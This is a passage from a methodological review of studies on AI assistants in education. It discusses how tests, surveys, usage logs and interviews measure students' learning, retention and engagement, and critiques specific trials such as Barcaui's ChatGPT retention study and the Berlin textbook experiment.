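An assistant can turn an inference question into a recall question. If a student asks it why the farmers gave up cheese and it explains, the inference question tests only whether that student remembers the explanation, while a student in the control group still has to work out the answer. The assisted group could therefore score higher on inference questions without being any better at drawing inferences. The fish question is harder for an assistant to answer in advance, but not impossible. Researchers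 who keep usage logs can check which test questions the assistant had already answered and report scores on the others separately.

Application questions are a simple kind of transfer test, in which students use what they learned on a problem they haven't seen. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 participants each worked with one of three AI tools, then independently solved a programming problem that tested the same concept in a different setting. Experts marked the solutions, and so did an automatic judge that ran the code against test cases. The two sets of scores correlated closely (0.92 to 0.96), but the experts could also give credit for a partly correct method that failed the test cases. Because all three groups used AI, the study can compare the tools with each other but can't show whether any of them is better than working without AI.

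Transfer tests are difficult to design because researchers must decide how different the new problem should be. Students can repeat the steps they remember if only the numbers have changed, but a test that changes almost everything may mostly measure general ability, which an hour with an assistant is unlikely to alter.

### Why retention needs its own test

Students forget fastest in the first hours and days after studying, so a lead on an immediate test may be gone within a week. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for things that make studying harder but help memories last, such as retrieving an answer from memory or working it out oneself. An assistant that removes this effort might help students on an immediate test but leave them remembering less a month later.

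Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, studied 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university between October 2024 and January 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the free web version of ChatGPT, which was labelled GPT-4. The others were to use course notes, library databases, textbooks and web searches without AI. Each student had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students to a session without telling them its purpose, so that they would not revise, and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

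The ChatGPT group answered 57.5 percent of the questions correctly and the control group 68.5 percent, a difference of about two questions, or 0.68 SD.

Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the control group. That 29 percent loss is substantial, but it probably doesn't explain the result. Among those who took the test, the control group averaged 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. To cancel that gap, the 17 missing ChatGPT users would have had to outscore the 18 missing control students by an average of nearly 3 points.

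The interpretation of the gap is less certain. Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT users forgot faster, and plots forgetting curves that start at 100 percent for both groups. That starting point is an assumption, because nobody tested the students just after the talks. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less in the first place. The paper is also unclear about how much of the test each student had prepared for. Barcaui describes a common set of topics that everyone studied, but also writes that each student received one topic by lot. The test covered the full set, so if students prepared only their own topic, most of the questions were about things they had at best heard in a classmate's talk.

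Barcaui did not check whether the control group avoided AI, and about 62 percent of those students frequently used ChatGPT or similar tools. Undetected AI use would normally have narrowed the gap between the groups, so the true difference could be larger.

Students with ChatGPT also reported studying for less time, 3.2 hours against 5.8. After Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in scores fell from 1.1 to 0.65 points out of ten, which he takes as evidence that ChatGPT did harm beyond reducing study time. The adjustment relies on students' memory of how long they had worked. The paper also reports a test statistic of 4.92 for the difference in hours, but its own averages and standard deviations give about 10.9. This may be a misprint, but the discrepancy makes the adjusted figure hard to rely on.

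A more basic objection to adjusting for study time is that saving time is one of an assistant's effects. For this reason, Bergh and Vassar (2026) did not adjust for study time in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. They wanted to estimate the total effect of the tool, including any effect of finishing sooner.

Their experiment at the University of New South Wales also included an immediate test, which Barcaui's lacked. First-year computing students had 30 minutes for three short tasks in the programming language C. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the control group could use Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis included 55 of the 59 students. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the tasks, and the control group scored 69 percent. On an unaided quiz immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the control group 53 percent. Two days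 later, the scores were 39 percent and 52 percent. Both groups forgot very little, and at a similar rate, so the ChatGPT group's deficit was already present at the end of the session and was not due to faster forgetting.

Bergh and Vassar used the same ten questions in both quizzes, which makes the scores easy to compare. But answering a question once helps people remember the answer, so the first quiz may have slowed the forgetting that the second was meant to measure. The students also knew that a follow-up was coming and completed it online. Contractor and Reyes didn't tell their students that more tests were coming, and held the later one in person.

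An immediate test can also miss a benefit that appears later. In a school trial with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) had some learners program with OpenAI Codex, a code-writing model. According to Contractor and Reyes, the Codex group did no better than the control group on an immediate unaided test (−0.05 SD) but scored 0.41 SD higher on code-modification tasks a week later. The later difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence of a delayed benefit.

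### Essays and course grades

An essay can show whether students can connect ideas and support an argument, which is hard to test with multiple-choice questions. Marking an essay takes judgement, and markers who know which students had the assistant may let their expectations influence their marks. At Middlebury, three or four people with postgraduate degrees marked each essay without knowing who had written it or under which condition. Contractor and Reyes averaged these marks with scores from a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, partly because the human markers might have known little about topics such as gene editing.

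Even when names are hidden, a human marker may recognise AI-written prose and mark it down, while a language model used as a marker may give it higher marks. Both are risks when students write an essay with access to ChatGPT, though such an essay measures assisted performance anyway. They matter much less when everyone writes unaided, as in the second essay at Middlebury.

Course grades matter most to students and reflect months of work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Introductory Computer Science Education* (2024) used final scores as the outcome in a semester-long study of 50 students. It reported that students with CodeTutor, an assistant the researchers had built, improved significantly more than those without it. But final scores often include homework, and if students did the homework with the assistant, some of the gain may be assisted performance, as in the Munich exercise.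 Exam marks therefore need to be reported separately, as in the trial across 19 universities by Li and colleagues, which used exams taken without AI.

Instructors usually know which students had the assistant, and may have built it themselves, which could bias their marking. For example, an instructor who believes in the tool might round borderline work up by two points only for its users. In a course where marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, this would produce an effect of 0.2 SD if all the work were borderline, and a smaller one otherwise. Anonymous marking, a second marker or machine scoring would prevent this bias.

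Grading on a curve can hide a real effect. If the top fifth of every section of a course gets an A, a section in which everyone learned more will have the same share of As as any other. A trial that randomises whole sections would then find no difference in grades, even if the assistant improved learning.

### How a test can hide or exaggerate an effect

A test can be too easy to show improvement. If the control group averages 95 percent, no assistant can raise the average by more than 5 points. This ceiling effect may have affected a study by Ba and colleagues (2024), in which 77 medical interns at Sun Yat-sen University in China spent two weeks learning paediatric cardiology with ChatGPT or through ordinary bedside teaching. On a closed-book exam, the ChatGPT group scored 0.07 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Contractor and Reyes note that both groups scored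 close to the maximum, so the result is weak evidence about whether either had learned more. A test that nearly everyone fails can also hide differences between groups.

Tests with few questions are imprecise. Suppose a student knows 60 percent of the material and the questions are a random sample of it. The student's score will vary from test to test with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*), where *n* is the number of questions. This is 22 percentage points with five questions, 15 with ten and 11 with twenty. The surprise exam for dental students at European University Cyprus had ten questions.

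In a large group, these errors mostly average out, so the difference in points between the groups stays about right. But they also spread the scores out, which makes the effect size smaller. If *r* is the reliability of a test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students, then

measured effect size = true effect size × √*r*.

A true effect of 0.40 SD will look like 0.28 SD on a test with a reliability of 0.5, and 0.36 SD on one with a reliability of 0.82, the reliability Barcaui reports. Two trials can therefore produce different effect sizes for the same gain in learning just because one used a longer or better test.

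When a test has few questions, one point that the chatbot happened to explain well can also decide the result. Contractor and Reyes checked for this by leaving out each question in turn, and the gain remained.

Questions can fit one group's experience better than the other's. In the quiz by Bergh and Vassar, some questions were about the students' own programs, and the first required them to reproduce a line of code they had submitted. Straight after the session, 85 percent of the control group did so accurately, compared with 48 percent of the ChatGPT group. People remember code better when they have written it themselves. The poorer recall is a real loss for the ChatGPT group, but it doesn't show which group could write a better program the following week.

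The bias can also favour the assistant. If researchers write the test from the same notes that they gave an AI tutor, its users may have practised the tested points while the control group covered the whole chapter. A school trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues (2025), in which students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, is a clear example. One outcome, a total score, included AI and digital skills, which the programme taught directly to the Copilot group. Contractor and Reyes left that score out of their comparison of trials and used the English results, a gain of 0.24 SD. The gain was 0.21 SD on an ordinary end-of-term exam that was not designed around the chatbot.

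Finally, students may get help on a test that is meant to be unaided. Even with two proctors in each room at Middlebury, having had access to AI made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, by 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors and 9.6 points according to the students. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 points of the 7.2-point gain. When they excluded everyone who admitted to breaking the rules, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any violations on the test a week later, so the smaller gain on that test is more reliable.

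## What can surveys, interviews and usage records show about engagement?

Researchers measure engagement, meaning how involved students are in their learning, partly to explain test scores, which don't show how a student studied. Two students can both score 60 percent even if one questioned the assistant for an hour and the other skimmed a summary. Engagement also matters over a semester, because a student who stops using the assistant in week four can't learn from it in week ten.

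### Three kinds of engagement

Engagement can mean what students do (behavioural engagement), how they feel about studying (emotional engagement) or how much mental effort they make (cognitive engagement). In *Norwegian validation of the University Student Engagement Inventory*, Løken, Hanssen and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire covering all three on 833 students. Students rate 15 statements, five for each kind, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). *Teacher Support, Academic Self-Efficacy, Student Engagement, and Academic Achievement* describes an online-class version of the Student Engagement Scale, which has 22 statements. The scale adds a fourth kind, agentic engagement, which covers students' attempts to shape the teaching ("I offer suggestions about how to make the online class better").

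| Kind | Statement from the Inventory | Statement from the Scale | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | "I usually do my homework on time" | "I pay attention in online class" | Usage logs, attendance, contributions in class |
| Emotional | "I am interested in schoolwork" | "I enjoy learning new things in online class" | Ratings of enjoyment, motivation or frustration |
| Cognitive | "I try to integrate subjects from different disciplines into my general knowledge" | "I try to connect what I am learning with my own experiences" | Ratings of mental effort, the content of questions to the assistant |

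Studies differ in how they divide engagement into types. Løken and colleagues count attention as behaviour, while *University Student Engagement Inventory (USEI)*, which tests the same questionnaire on four continents, puts attention to the teacher under emotion. When a trial reports "higher engagement", it is therefore worth checking which questions it used.

Most of these statements are about habits, such as whether a student "usually" does the homework on time. One afternoon with a chatbot is unlikely to change a habit, so the questionnaires suit semester-long studies better than lab sessions.

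### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to different statements go together. For *k* statements whose answers have similar spreads and an average correlation of *r* with each other,

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Five statements with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. The four parts of the Student Engagement Scale had alphas between 0.90 and 0.92, which is high. But alpha also rises with the number of statements. Twelve statements with an average correlation of only 0.3 have an alpha of 0.84, even though they may cover several different things.

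A questionnaire is valid if it measures what its makers intend. Løken and colleagues found that the answers fell into the three expected groups, and that students with higher scores had failed fewer courses and thought less often about dropping out. This is reasonable evidence of validity, but students reported their failures and doubts in the same anonymous survey, and someone in a bad mood may answer all of it more gloomily. Comparing the scores with university records would have been a stronger test.

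Many AI trials measure each feeling with a single question instead of a validated questionnaire. Contractor and Reyes had students rate their enjoyment of the learning task from 0 to 10. Access to AI raised the average by 0.58 points, from 5.22, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Students' ratings of how skilled or effective they felt barely changed. A single question is quick to answer, but researchers can't use Cronbach's alpha to check its internal consistency, and any ambiguity in its wording affects the whole result.

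### Measuring mental effort

The best-known scale for mental effort, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), comes from aerospace research. Hart and Staveland developed it in the 1980s to measure the workload people experience during a task. After the task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, included the scale.

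Researchers often combine the six ratings into one total. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a warning that this can hide where the load comes from. This is a serious problem in studies of learning. One student might rate mental demand at 80 out of 100, effort at 70 and frustration at 15, while another rates them at 30, 45 and 90. Both sets add up to 165, but the first student was probably thinking hard about the subject, while the second may have been struggling with the software.

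A lower total is just as ambiguous, because an assistant might save a student from hunting for a definition, which is no loss, or from working out an argument, which may be the point of the exercise. Trials should report the six ratings separately, alongside scores from a test taken without the assistant.

### Can students judge their own learning?

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues showed that students can feel they are learning less while they learn more. Their experiment included 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard. Kestin and Miller, who later ran the AI tutor trial there, also co-wrote the paper.

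The researchers randomly split each course into two groups for two consecutive classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In the passive version, the instructor explained the material and solved example problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active version, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions. Every student had one class of each type, with identical slides and handouts. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test.

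Students scored 0.46 SD higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to fluency. A polished lecture is easy to follow, and students take that ease as a sign of learning, whereas struggling with a problem makes them aware of what they don't know. Students with a stronger physics background judged their learning somewhat more accurately.

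If the same thing happens with language models, a general chatbot that explains everything smoothly will get better ratings than an AI tutor that makes students work, regardless of which teaches more. The Munich trial is consistent with this, since students rated ChatGPT as more helpful than Iris but learned about the same amount with either.

Students' impressions of their learning are not always misleading, however. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a later randomised crossover trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges. In the Harvard AI tutor trial, engagement ratings and test scores both favoured the tutor. Because the mismatch between ratings and learning varies by setting, researchers can't correct for it by adjusting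 satisfaction ratings by a fixed amount.

In a study by Contractor and Reyes, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 ("I know nothing about this topic") to 10 ("I am an expert"). In the control group, the average rating rose from 1.6 before the session to 4.8 after it, while the share of correct test answers rose from 31 to 56 percent. Both figures had dropped a week later, so this group's ratings reflected both learning and forgetting.

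But the self-ratings did not reflect the extra learning in the AI group, which rated its knowledge 0.10 points lower than the control group rated its own, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Students can tell that they know more than they did an hour ago, but each experienced only one condition, so they probably could not tell that they knew slightly more than they would have without ChatGPT.

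Knowledge ratings rose by about three points both among students with access to ChatGPT and in the control group. Someone who had surveyed only the students with access might have credited ChatGPT for the increase.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. The control group expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, or about two and a half of the ten questions. The measured effect was 3.9 points, less than half a question. More than 80 percent of Middlebury students already used AI, so these students were not new to chatbots. Perhaps they were thinking of how much AI helps with an assignment and assumed they would retain the knowledge.

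Students who had been given access estimated an average gain of only 3.0 points in their own scores, close to the measured effect. This average doesn't show that individual students judged the effect accurately, because it combines many estimates of no difference with some of large gains. The same students estimated that AI raised other people's scores by 11.2 points.

### Self-reports against usage logs

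Students may also misreport what they did. In the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes could check this directly because they had both a survey and the logs of the ChatGPT accounts they provided. The figures below are shares of all students with access.

| Use of AI | Students' own reports | ChatGPT logs |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

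The students answered the survey about a week after the session, so some will have forgotten how they used ChatGPT. But forgetting should affect all three uses, and the gap between reported and logged use is larger for writing. The reported share was about four-fifths of the logged share for explanations, but only about three-fifths for drafting and editing. Some students were probably reluctant to admit that ChatGPT had written for them, even though the rules allowed it. The gap could well be wider in an ordinary course, where this might count as cheating.

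The logs need interpretation too. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort 435 prompts into six categories, and counted a student under "drafting" if even one prompt fitted. A student who asked for a single sentence would therefore be counted, but might honestly answer in the survey that ChatGPT hadn't drafted anything. About a fifth of the prompts went into "other", mostly replies such as "yes" and off-topic questions. One prompt in this category was "keyboard shortcuts to copy and paste", which suggests the student was about to copy ChatGPT's text.

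A log from one assistant also doesn't record students' use of other tools. This mattered little at Middlebury, where access raised the use of other models by only about 3 percentage points. But over a semester, a student who appears unengaged in the log because they never open the university's assistant may be using ChatGPT every evening.

Usage logs also don't show what students do away from the keyboard. A ten-minute gap between messages could mean careful reading or a phone call, and a long conversation could result from curiosity or from repeated unhelpful answers. Watching students in person doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can pretend to be engaged. *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement*, based on work at two pharmacy schools, identifies such pretense as a significant and overlooked problem.

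Logs are better evidence than surveys of how students used a particular tool, but surveys are needed for everything else. At Middlebury, the survey platform also periodically saved students' essays so researchers could spot large blocks of pasted text.

### What interviews add

Interviews can explain behaviour that a usage log only records. In *TreeReader*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) began work on a new reading assistant by interviewing six graduate researchers in chemistry, artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction. Five of them already used language models to summarise papers. They found the summaries useful mainly for papers outside their own field, because on familiar topics the summaries were too wordy. Three used NotebookLM, a Google tool, to listen to papers. A log would show that a reader requested a summary but not that the paper was outside the reader's field,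 and a survey with a fixed list of uses might well leave out listening.

In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same order, which makes answers easy to count. Zhang and colleagues used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer covers set topics but can follow up on surprising answers. Volunteers are the easiest to recruit for interviews, but they tend to have strong opinions or spare time. Deslauriers and colleagues instead chose 17 students who resembled the whole group in their physics knowledge, attitudes to physics and final grades.

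Fifteen of the 17 students found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture. Fourteen mentioned frustration or confusion, and ten worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. None complained about group work, which teachers often assume students dislike. The sample is too small to give precise percentages for the whole course, but the responses suggest what an instructor should change first.

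These students could compare the two classes because they had attended both. Students in between-subjects trials rarely can, and researchers often interview only those who had the assistant, as Chen and Leitch planned to do with five of theirs. If all five say they read more carefully than last term, the assistant may be the reason, or the course may be harder. Interviewing the control group could help distinguish these explanations, because those students might report the same change. They could also say what help they found elsewhere, including any chatbots they were not supposed to use.

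Surveys can show how many students don't use an assistant and why, which interviews with enthusiastic users would not. In Los Angeles Pacific University's *Understanding Barriers to AI Adoption in Higher Education*, 68 percent of students reported not using the university's assistant, Spark, in the summer term of 2024. Of the reasons students gave, 41 percent were that they didn't need it. Other students had forgotten about it, didn't know how to use it or preferred ChatGPT.

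### Turning answers into data

To analyse interviews or written answers, researchers usually draw up a list of themes with definitions, called a codebook, and mark where each theme appears. A second person then codes the same material independently. If the two often disagree, the definitions are probably too vague for anyone else to reproduce the result.

Raw agreement can flatter the coders, because some of it arises by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

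kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant label students' ChatGPT conversations and compared the labels with a language model's. The labels matched 87 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT had done some of the student's work. The model labelled 44 percent of conversations this way. If the research assistant did so about as often, random labelling at that rate would produce matches 0.44 × 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.56 = 51 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.73, which is good. If two coders each found a theme in only 5 percent of passages, they would agree more than 90 percent of the time by chance, so 90 percent agreement would not show that their coding was reliable.

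Language models now do some of this coding alone. All 205 students who finished the Middlebury experiment wrote about how AI affects learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 coded their answers for 15 possible mechanisms, such as explaining concepts or making students dependent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 coded them again, and when one model assigned a mechanism, the other did so 88 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random coding. Trained human coders had reached the same level in an earlier study of economic explanations. This agreement shows reliability but not validity, because two models trained on much the same text may miscode a sarcastic answer in the same way. It still makes sense for a person to read a sample.

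### The Los Angeles Pacific University study

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of AI Course Assistants on the Student Learning Experience*, Hanshaw, Vance and Brewer (2024) used questionnaires and course records to study an optional AI assistant. They found higher motivation among students with an assistant but no difference in how engaged students felt.

The trial included 92 undergraduates at Los Angeles Pacific University, aged 19 to 64, in online courses on biblical literature and introductory psychology. Enrolment software randomly placed 52 of them in three sections with an assistant and 40 in two sections without one. The company Nectir supplied the assistants, which were instructed to use Socratic questioning and not to do students' work. The paper doesn't give the model or the dates, but Nectir's website mentions GPT-4, and the company was advertising the results there by May 2024.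 The trial used only course grades, with no separate test taken without the assistant.

In the study by Hanshaw and colleagues, students with an assistant scored 0.68 points higher on intrinsic motivation (p = 0.0002). The researchers measured this with 12 statements adapted from an established survey, the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire. They report an alpha of 0.74 for the original intrinsic goals scale but none for their own version. Some of the statements do concern intrinsic motivation, such as "I liked what I was learning in this class", but at least four are about expecting to succeed, including "I think I will receive a good grade in this class". Students answered in week seven, when they presumably had a fair idea of their marks, and marks were higher in the group with the assistant. Part of the difference in "motivation" scores may therefore just reflect students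 correctly predicting their grades.

Hanshaw and colleagues measured felt engagement by asking students in the final week to rate a single statement, "I felt engaged throughout the course". They suggest that the university's success coaches, who contact students every week, had already made everyone feel engaged. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't give the average ratings, which would show whether they had room to rise. The two results are also compatible, since a student can expect a good grade without feeling especially involved.

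The comparison between the groups is weaker than random assignment would suggest. There were only two control sections, so one strict marker or one badly run section could produce a difference. Two of the three sections with an assistant studied the Bible, compared with one of the two without, and the main analysis doesn't separate the courses or adjust for earlier grades.

Another problem is that a few students may account for much of the difference in final marks. Marks averaged 88 percent with the assistant and 78 percent without it, and the standard deviations were 15 and 26 points, respectively. The wide spread in the control group suggests that a few students scored close to zero, perhaps because they stopped handing in work. If three of the 40 control students scored zero, the other 37 must have averaged 84 percent, and those three would account for well over half the gap. The assistant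 may have kept students from giving up, which would be valuable, but three students would be very weak evidence of that.

Hanshaw and colleagues declare no competing interests, but they acknowledge that Nectir provided the assistants and trained the researchers to set them up. Nectir's promotional page, *How Los Angeles Pacific University Boosted Student Motivation by 36%* (Ghai, 2024), quotes two of the three authors praising the product and reports that the university has put it in every course. The university therefore had a stake in a good result before the paper came out.

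The 36 percent in that headline looks like a misunderstanding of the paper's effect size for motivation, a Cliff's delta of 0.356. To calculate Cliff's delta, researchers pair every student in one group with every student in the other. They then take the share of pairs in which the assisted student scored higher and subtract the share in which the control student did. The result is not a percentage increase in motivation. If motivation had risen by 36 percent, a gain of 0.68 points would mean that the control group averaged only 1.9.

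The largest gap in the evidence is that the paper doesn't report how many students used the assistant, which was optional. If only 32 percent used it, as in the summer of 2024, and it affected nobody else, it would have had to raise its users' marks by about 32 percentage points (10.4 / 0.32) to produce the reported difference of 10.4 points. Take-up may have been much higher in the trial. Nectir's logs could presumably have shown the actual figure.

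## Do students understand a text better when they study it with an assistant?

The Los Angeles Pacific trial covered whole courses. An experiment with a single text shows comprehension more clearly, because everyone reads the same pages for about the same time and is tested only on those pages.

An assistant could help students understand a text by explaining sentences they are stuck on. It could also weaken their understanding if they ask for the main points and skip the pages, or let it do the selecting and rephrasing that would have fixed the ideas in their memory. Both can happen in one sitting, and a test score measures only the net effect.

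### The Berlin textbook experiment

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, report the closest test of an AI tutor against independent study. In February 2025, students from many fields worked in separate cubicles in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. They first read five pages of an introductory economics textbook for 15 minutes and took a 25-question test to measure their starting level. They then had 25 minutes for seven more pages.

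A computer randomly assigned each student to one of three groups for those 25 minutes. The control group had only the text, a second group also had a chat window with the assistant the whole time, and a third group got the chat window after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the assistant, earning 25 cents for each correct answer. Students could not open other websites on the computers, and the experimenters checked that everyone had closed the study windows. They missed two students, whom Fischer and colleagues excluded, leaving 334.

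The assistant was the chatbot on acemate, a commercial learning platform whose co-founder collaborated on the study. It runs on GPT-4 and looks up matching passages in the course text before it answers. Fischer and colleagues call it an AI tutor, but it is a reading assistant by the definitions used so far because it answered questions about a text.

| | No AI | Assistant throughout | Assistant after ten minutes |
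|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 112 | 102 | 120 |
| Reading before the first question | – | 5.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Questions asked | – | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Unaided test, relative to the control group | – | +0.34 SD | +0.13 SD |
| 95 percent range | – | 0.11 to 0.56 SD | −0.11 to 0.37 SD |

Students with full access scored 8.6 percent higher than the control group. If the control group averaged 15 correct answers out of 25, students with full access would have averaged about 1.3 more. The two groups with an assistant, taken together, scored 0.23 standard deviations above the control group.

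The gain was statistically significant for students who had the assistant from the start (full access), but not for those with delayed access. The difference between the two gains narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.066), although the abstract calls it significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage of full access runs from about −0.01 to 0.42 SD. These results therefore don't show that the assistant only works when students have it from the start.

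Fischer and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that ten minutes of enforced reading would help. The trial is fairly strong evidence against that prediction and weaker evidence that the delay did harm. Students in the delayed group got the assistant later and also had it for ten minutes less, so the trial can't separate the two effects. They still asked slightly more questions, so a lack of use doesn't explain their lower scores.

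### Did the assistant replace reading?

Students with full access to the chat window asked few questions at first and more as the session went on. Students with delayed access asked many questions as soon as the window opened, then fewer and fewer. Per minute of access, they asked about twice as many questions as the students with full access, and their questions were slightly longer. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the delayed-access students had collected questions while they had to read without the assistant, whereas students with full access could resolve confusion as it arose. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results.

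Fischer and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the students' questions by purpose. Students with full access scored higher, even though summaries, simplified explanations and flashcards, the kinds of help people usually worry about, made up a larger share of their requests (by 7 percentage points). Definitions, theory and examples made up a smaller share (by 8 points). Both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

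The paper's title says that the assistant did not crowd out reading effort. The evidence is that students with full access read for 5.7 minutes before asking their first question. That is enough time for about two of the seven pages at the pace set in the first part of the experiment, which was three minutes per page. The paper has no measure of how students divided the other 19 minutes between the textbook and the chat window. Six questions leave plenty of time for reading, so most students probably continued with the text, but showing this would require eye-tracking or something similar. The test scores are better evidence. Even if students with full access read less, they knew more at the end than students who could only read.

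When asked how long someone should read before turning to the assistant, the control group said 17 minutes on average and the other groups about 15.5. The students with full access, who did best, started using it far earlier than that. Enjoyment and confidence did not closely match gains in score either. Only the group with delayed access enjoyed preparing for the test significantly more than the control group (by 0.31 SD), and its confidence rose as much as that of the group with full access, but its gain in score was much smaller.

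### Who gained in Berlin

Fischer and colleagues report that the assistant mainly helped students who knew less at the start and who were better at regulating their own study. The table pools the two groups that used an assistant and shows their gain over the control group for students below and above a cutoff on each trait.

| Trait | Gain for students low on it | Gain for students high on it |
|---|---|---|
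| Score on the first test | 0.35 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Tendency to procrastinate | 0.35 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Wish not to be bored | 0.50 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Reading books for pleasure | 0.13 SD | 0.34 SD |
| Experience with AI tools | 0.26 SD | 0.22 SD |

Only the contrast for boredom is statistically significant (p is about 0.02), and multiplying that p-value by five to allow for the five comparisons gives about 0.08. Fischer and colleagues call the results only suggestive. The evidence that weaker students gain more is a difference of 0.18 SD with a standard error of 0.21, which could easily be due to chance.

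The boredom result also suggests that the chat window did not help simply by keeping restless students awake through a slow task (seven pages in 25 minutes). If it had, the students who most wanted to avoid boredom should have gained the most, but they gained nothing.

Gains also varied by subject. They were 0.59 SD for humanities students, who scored lowest in the control group, and 0.07 SD for economics and management students, who scored highest. This is consistent with the assistant clarifying unfamiliar ideas, though each subject had few students.

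### When students can take notes

Participants in the Berlin study could not take notes, highlight or annotate. This kept differences in these habits from affecting the comparison, but it also prevented the control group from studying as many students normally do. A chatbot that improves comprehension compared with silent reading might not improve it compared with reading and taking notes.

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, tested 14- and 15-year-olds at seven secondary schools in England between March and July 2024. Each of the 344 students in the analysis studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The first group used a chatbot for one passage and typed notes on the other. The second group used the chatbot alone for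 one passage and the chatbot together with notes for the other. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to define words, explain concepts and summarise. Three days later, the students took an unannounced, unaided test.

| Average score | Group 1, chatbot | Group 1, notes | Group 2, chatbot | Group 2, chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
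| Facts from the text (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Students scored about 0.36 SD higher on comprehension, which required connecting ideas and drawing inferences, when they took notes than when they used the chatbot, and about 0.48 SD higher on facts. These are large differences for 15 minutes of work. Students spent about a minute longer on the task when they took notes, but time on task didn't predict their scores.

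Students who could both use the chatbot and take notes did slightly better than with the chatbot alone, but taking notes alone gave a clearly larger advantage. Students with both tools typed about as many words as those who only took notes, but many of the words were the chatbot's. In a quarter of their notepads, more than 70 percent of the three-word sequences also appeared in its replies. Kreijkes and colleagues caution that the students with both tools and those who only took notes were different groups, and that they had not designed the study to compare them. Even so, this is probably the best evidence in any of these experiments of a chatbot replacing part of students' own work, in this case the writing rather than the reading.

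The study can't show whether using the chatbot was better or worse than just reading the text, because it had no reading-only group. Kreijkes and colleagues left that group out partly because they had too few students and partly because they assumed that almost any activity would beat passive reading, which would have made it an easy comparison for the chatbot. The test also covered only the passages, so one student who asked why America was afraid of communism would have earned few marks for anything learned from the answer.

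More students preferred the chatbot (42 percent) than preferred notes (27 percent), and they rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text.

### AI notes in the margin

If the act of writing is what helps, readers should learn less from notes an AI writes than from notes they write themselves. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) compared the two kinds of notes and several mixtures of them. The participants were adults in the United States and Canada recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, so these are not trials with university students. The documents were about 500 words long and suited to 13-year-olds. Participants had to make three notes on each. Two hours later, without the text, they had 60 seconds to answer six multiple-choice questions per document. All the AI features used GPT-4.1 mini.

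In the largest of the three experiments, 32 people each read six documents, making a different kind of note each time:

- a summary written by the AI
- an AI summary with one or two words for the reader to fill in
- an AI answer to the reader's own question
- the reader's answer to a practice question from the AI
- the reader's own note, with comments from the AI
- the reader's own note, without AI

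The median score was 4 out of 6 with AI summaries and 5 with every other kind of note (p = 0.054). The difference in workload was much larger. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated AI summaries at 11.5 for mental demand and 10 for effort, and writing their own notes at 61 for mental demand and 62.5 for effort. AI summaries took a median of 4.0 minutes per document, summaries with blanks took 4.9, and the other kinds of note took longer.

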